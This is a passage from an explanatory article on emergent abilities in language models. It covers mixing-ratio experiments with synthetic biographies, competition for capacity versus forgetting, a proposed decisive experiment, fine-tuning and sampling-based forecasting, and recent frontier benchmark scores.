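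For 70-million-parameter models at mixing ratios above 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training time needed, as expected if only the number of exposures matters. Gu and colleagues fitted a power law to the training times at ratios of 0.3 and above. At 0.25, a model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as that curve predicted.

Raising the mixing ratio at a fixed size is easier but much less informative, because it increases both the number of exposures and the marginal value of the subset, and may also improve the odds that training finds a solution. In the question task, mean accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when sentences favouring the right rule reached 10% of the relevant data, though some seeds still scored 0%. The mixture changed how many runs learned the rule, which can happen without any capacity moving from other text.

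A mixture test is more useful when the theory predicts a specific number. For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was about 0.27 tokens per million for each person. Given the measured exponent of 1.152, the threshold for a 1-billion-parameter model should be near 0.1.

Gu and colleagues trained a partly pretrained model of that size on a mixture with 0.08 tokens per million about each person, and it scored at chance. When they discarded half of the people, this frequency rose to 0.16, and the model answered about 66% of the questions about the remaining people correctly. The prediction falls between these two frequencies. However, each person appeared only about 50 times in the first run and 100 times in the second, so too few exposures may have contributed to the first run's failure.

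### Equal exposures with less web text

Reducing the competing text while keeping the exposures constant separates these two influences. Gu and colleagues did this while checking their training settings, using 70-million-parameter models and biographies of 320,000 people. Each run contained 12.8 billion tokens of biographies, or about 400 exposures per person.

| Mixing ratio | Web text (billion tokens) | Accuracy on biographies |
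|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 19.2 | 39.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 87.1% |

The model with the most web text trained four times as long as the one with the least, yet it learned about almost none of the people. A lack of exposures can't explain this. Competition for capacity can explain it, but so can forgetting, because more web text also means more updates between two appearances of the same person.

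Two other checks give some evidence against forgetting. Smaller updates should erase less, but the pattern across mixing ratios was the same at three learning rates spanning a factor of 16. It was also the same for batches of 256 to 1,024 sequences, even though, at a mixing ratio of 0.2, going from the smallest to the largest cuts the gap between a person's appearances from about 300 updates to about 75. Gu and colleagues conclude that a fact's frequency per token matters, not its frequency per update.

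A ratio of 0.2 is some way below this model's threshold, so these checks could have missed a small benefit. Forgetting may also matter more for other subsets. In the OLMo experiments of *Why Larger Models Learn More*, long gaps did raise the loss on the comparison task.

### A very small rise in web loss

The stall or rise in web loss that capacity allocation predicts is often too small to measure.

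In the experiment with 1 billion parameters, the facts the model learned about the smaller group of people would fill about 2% of its parameters. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, losing that share raises the loss by about 0.003 nats. The web loss was 0.005 nats higher in this run than in the run that scored at chance. This fits the prediction, but there was only one run of each kind, so a difference this small could be random variation. For the model with 410 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 0.006 nats, so competition for capacity can't explain all of the measured rise of about 0.02 nats.

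Gu and colleagues also continued training a 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies. When they added compact summaries of the facts, the model learned 20 times as many facts, while its loss on other text changed by only 0.001 nats. A change this small is consistent with competition for capacity, because the birth dates and occupations of all 277,000 people come to roughly 5.5 million bits, and storing all of them would raise the loss on other text by only about 0.001 nats.

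### Several explanations at once

*Why Larger Models Learn More* presents its account as complementary to explanations based on what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data. The addition models are an example of how these explanations can combine. They need a minimum number of layers to learn the task, and above that minimum, whether they learn it depends partly on chance.

Another example is finding the largest number in a list of 30. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on new lists after training on fewer than 3,500 different ones, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists. It must have learned a procedure, since it couldn't have memorized the answers. Success also changed abruptly with the mixing ratio, so the procedure may be indivisible and still have to compete with other text for the model's capacity.

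Evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't exclude the others. The most useful tests are those with a possible result that an explanation cannot produce.

### One experiment that combines the decisive tests

Researchers could combine these tests by extending the biography experiment. They would mix biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text at a ratio of 0.2 and train models of the same depth at seven widths, from about 50 to 200 million parameters. Training with 20 seeds at each width would give them a 96% chance of seeing at least one success at any width where the true success rate is 15%. They would measure the loss on the attributes. A loss of 32 nats per biography would mean that a model knows nothing about individual people.

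The researchers would then take a size just below the jump and train 20 seeds under each of these conditions:

- The baseline uses 12.8 billion tokens of biographies and 51.2 billion of web text.
- The long run uses the same mixture for eight times as many tokens.
- The reduced run keeps all the biography tokens but only 3.2 billion tokens of web text.
- The noise run replaces the web text with the same number of random tokens, which contain nothing to learn.

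A final test compares an ordinary run with a control run at a model size just above the jump. In the control, a program draws new attributes every time a person appears, so the text looks the same but contains no lasting facts to store. If web loss is higher in the ordinary run, the difference would come from learning the facts, not from having biographies in the data.

| Explanation | Baseline | Long run | Less web text | Noise | Web loss compared with the control |
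|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric artifact | Below 32 nats | Lower still | Below 32 | Below 32 | No sudden change at the jump |
| Indivisible skill | About 32 | About 32 | About 32 | About 32 | Little or no difference |
| Capacity allocation | About 32 | About 32 | Far below 32 | Far below 32 | Higher |
| Chance across seeds | Two clusters | Two clusters | Two clusters | Two clusters | Same in successful and failed runs |
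| Too little training | About 32 | Far below 32 | About 32 | About 32 | Little or no difference |

Each explanation predicts a different row of results, and a mixture of explanations would produce a mixture of rows. For example, if less web text turned two clusters into one group of successes, competition would be affecting the odds of success. A failure in the noise run would be ambiguous, because web text may help a model develop attention patterns that it also needs for biographies.

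The noise run doesn't fully separate storage from forgetting either, because random tokens don't push the parameters in a consistent direction. To separate the two, researchers could show the model each person several times in quick succession, then leave that person out for proportionally longer. The best division of capacity would stay the same, but forgetting should get worse.

The experiment is feasible at the smaller sizes. Gu and colleagues report that a 70-million-parameter model trains on a billion tokens in a quarter of an hour on eight graphics processors. At that speed, the baseline, reduced, noise and control runs together would take 416 processor-hours per seed, and each long run would take 1,024. They have already run versions of the experiment's first three conditions at this size, and the results match the row for capacity allocation. The main additions would be the noise,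 the control and many more seeds.

### Fine-tuning a smaller model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower dataset. If a small model then solves new examples of a task it used to fail, its architecture can represent the skill, which rules out the explanation that only larger models can. For random facts, fine-tuning shows only that the model has room to memorize them.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task sometimes made the ability appear at smaller scales. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models may have enough capacity for the task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training text.

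When fine-tuning succeeds, researchers still can't tell whether the model had lacked a skill because of too few examples or because of competition from other text, since fine-tuning adds examples and removes competing text at the same time. They could learn more by then training the model on its original mixture again. If the skill lasts, the mixture can sustain it, and the model had failed to learn it during pretraining through chance or too little training. If the skill fades, capacity allocation or interference is a more likely explanation.

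Fine-tuning could also help forecast a jump. Suppose the first gains appear at 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2 billion after 1,000 and at 4 billion after 100. The trend suggests that a large enough model will need no fine-tuning, but predicting its size requires an assumption about how many fine-tuning examples ordinary pretraining counts for. The predicted size is 8 billion parameters if it counts for ten examples and 16 billion if it counts for one.

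### Forecasting by repeated sampling

Repeated sampling, as in the PassUntil method, can detect progress while an ordinary test still scores the model at zero. If a model's success rate rises from 0.001% to 0.01% to 0.1% with each doubling in size, a forecaster can see the trend early. At the lowest rate, finding two successes takes about 200,000 attempts on average.

This works when the probability of success rises steadily before the jump, as it would with a metric artifact. It can't predict a jump if performance stays at chance until then. The 410-million-parameter biography models scored 0.39%, 0.42% and 0.45% at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where chance is 0.44%. A straight line through these scores predicts 0.48% at a ratio of 0.4, but the model trained at that ratio scored about 80%. More samples would only have given a more precise estimate of chance-level performance.

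Measurements inside the model might give a warning in such cases, because some networks develop useful features before their task loss falls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, lists forecasting among the safety uses of studying how models learn.

### Public scores of frontier models

The newest models seem to show a similar pattern, with a steady rise in average score and a sudden gain on one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many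 benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in six months (Epoch AI, September 2026).

Performance on one test rose much faster than a broad measure of performance, but we can't tell from these numbers whether capacity allocation was the cause. The models came from different companies and differ in training data, later training and tools. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts.

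The sizes of closed models are also uncertain. Gu and colleagues tried to infer them from how obscure a fact each model could recall. They estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The upper bound is about 40 times the lower, so outsiders can't tell whether a gain was abrupt as parameter count increased.

Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without fully explaining what causes it, and two benchmark trends are even weaker evidence about causes. To test capacity allocation in frontier models, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and publish each model's loss on subsets chosen in advance. Outsiders can already take these measurements on smaller models using Pythia and OLMo, whose models and training data are public.
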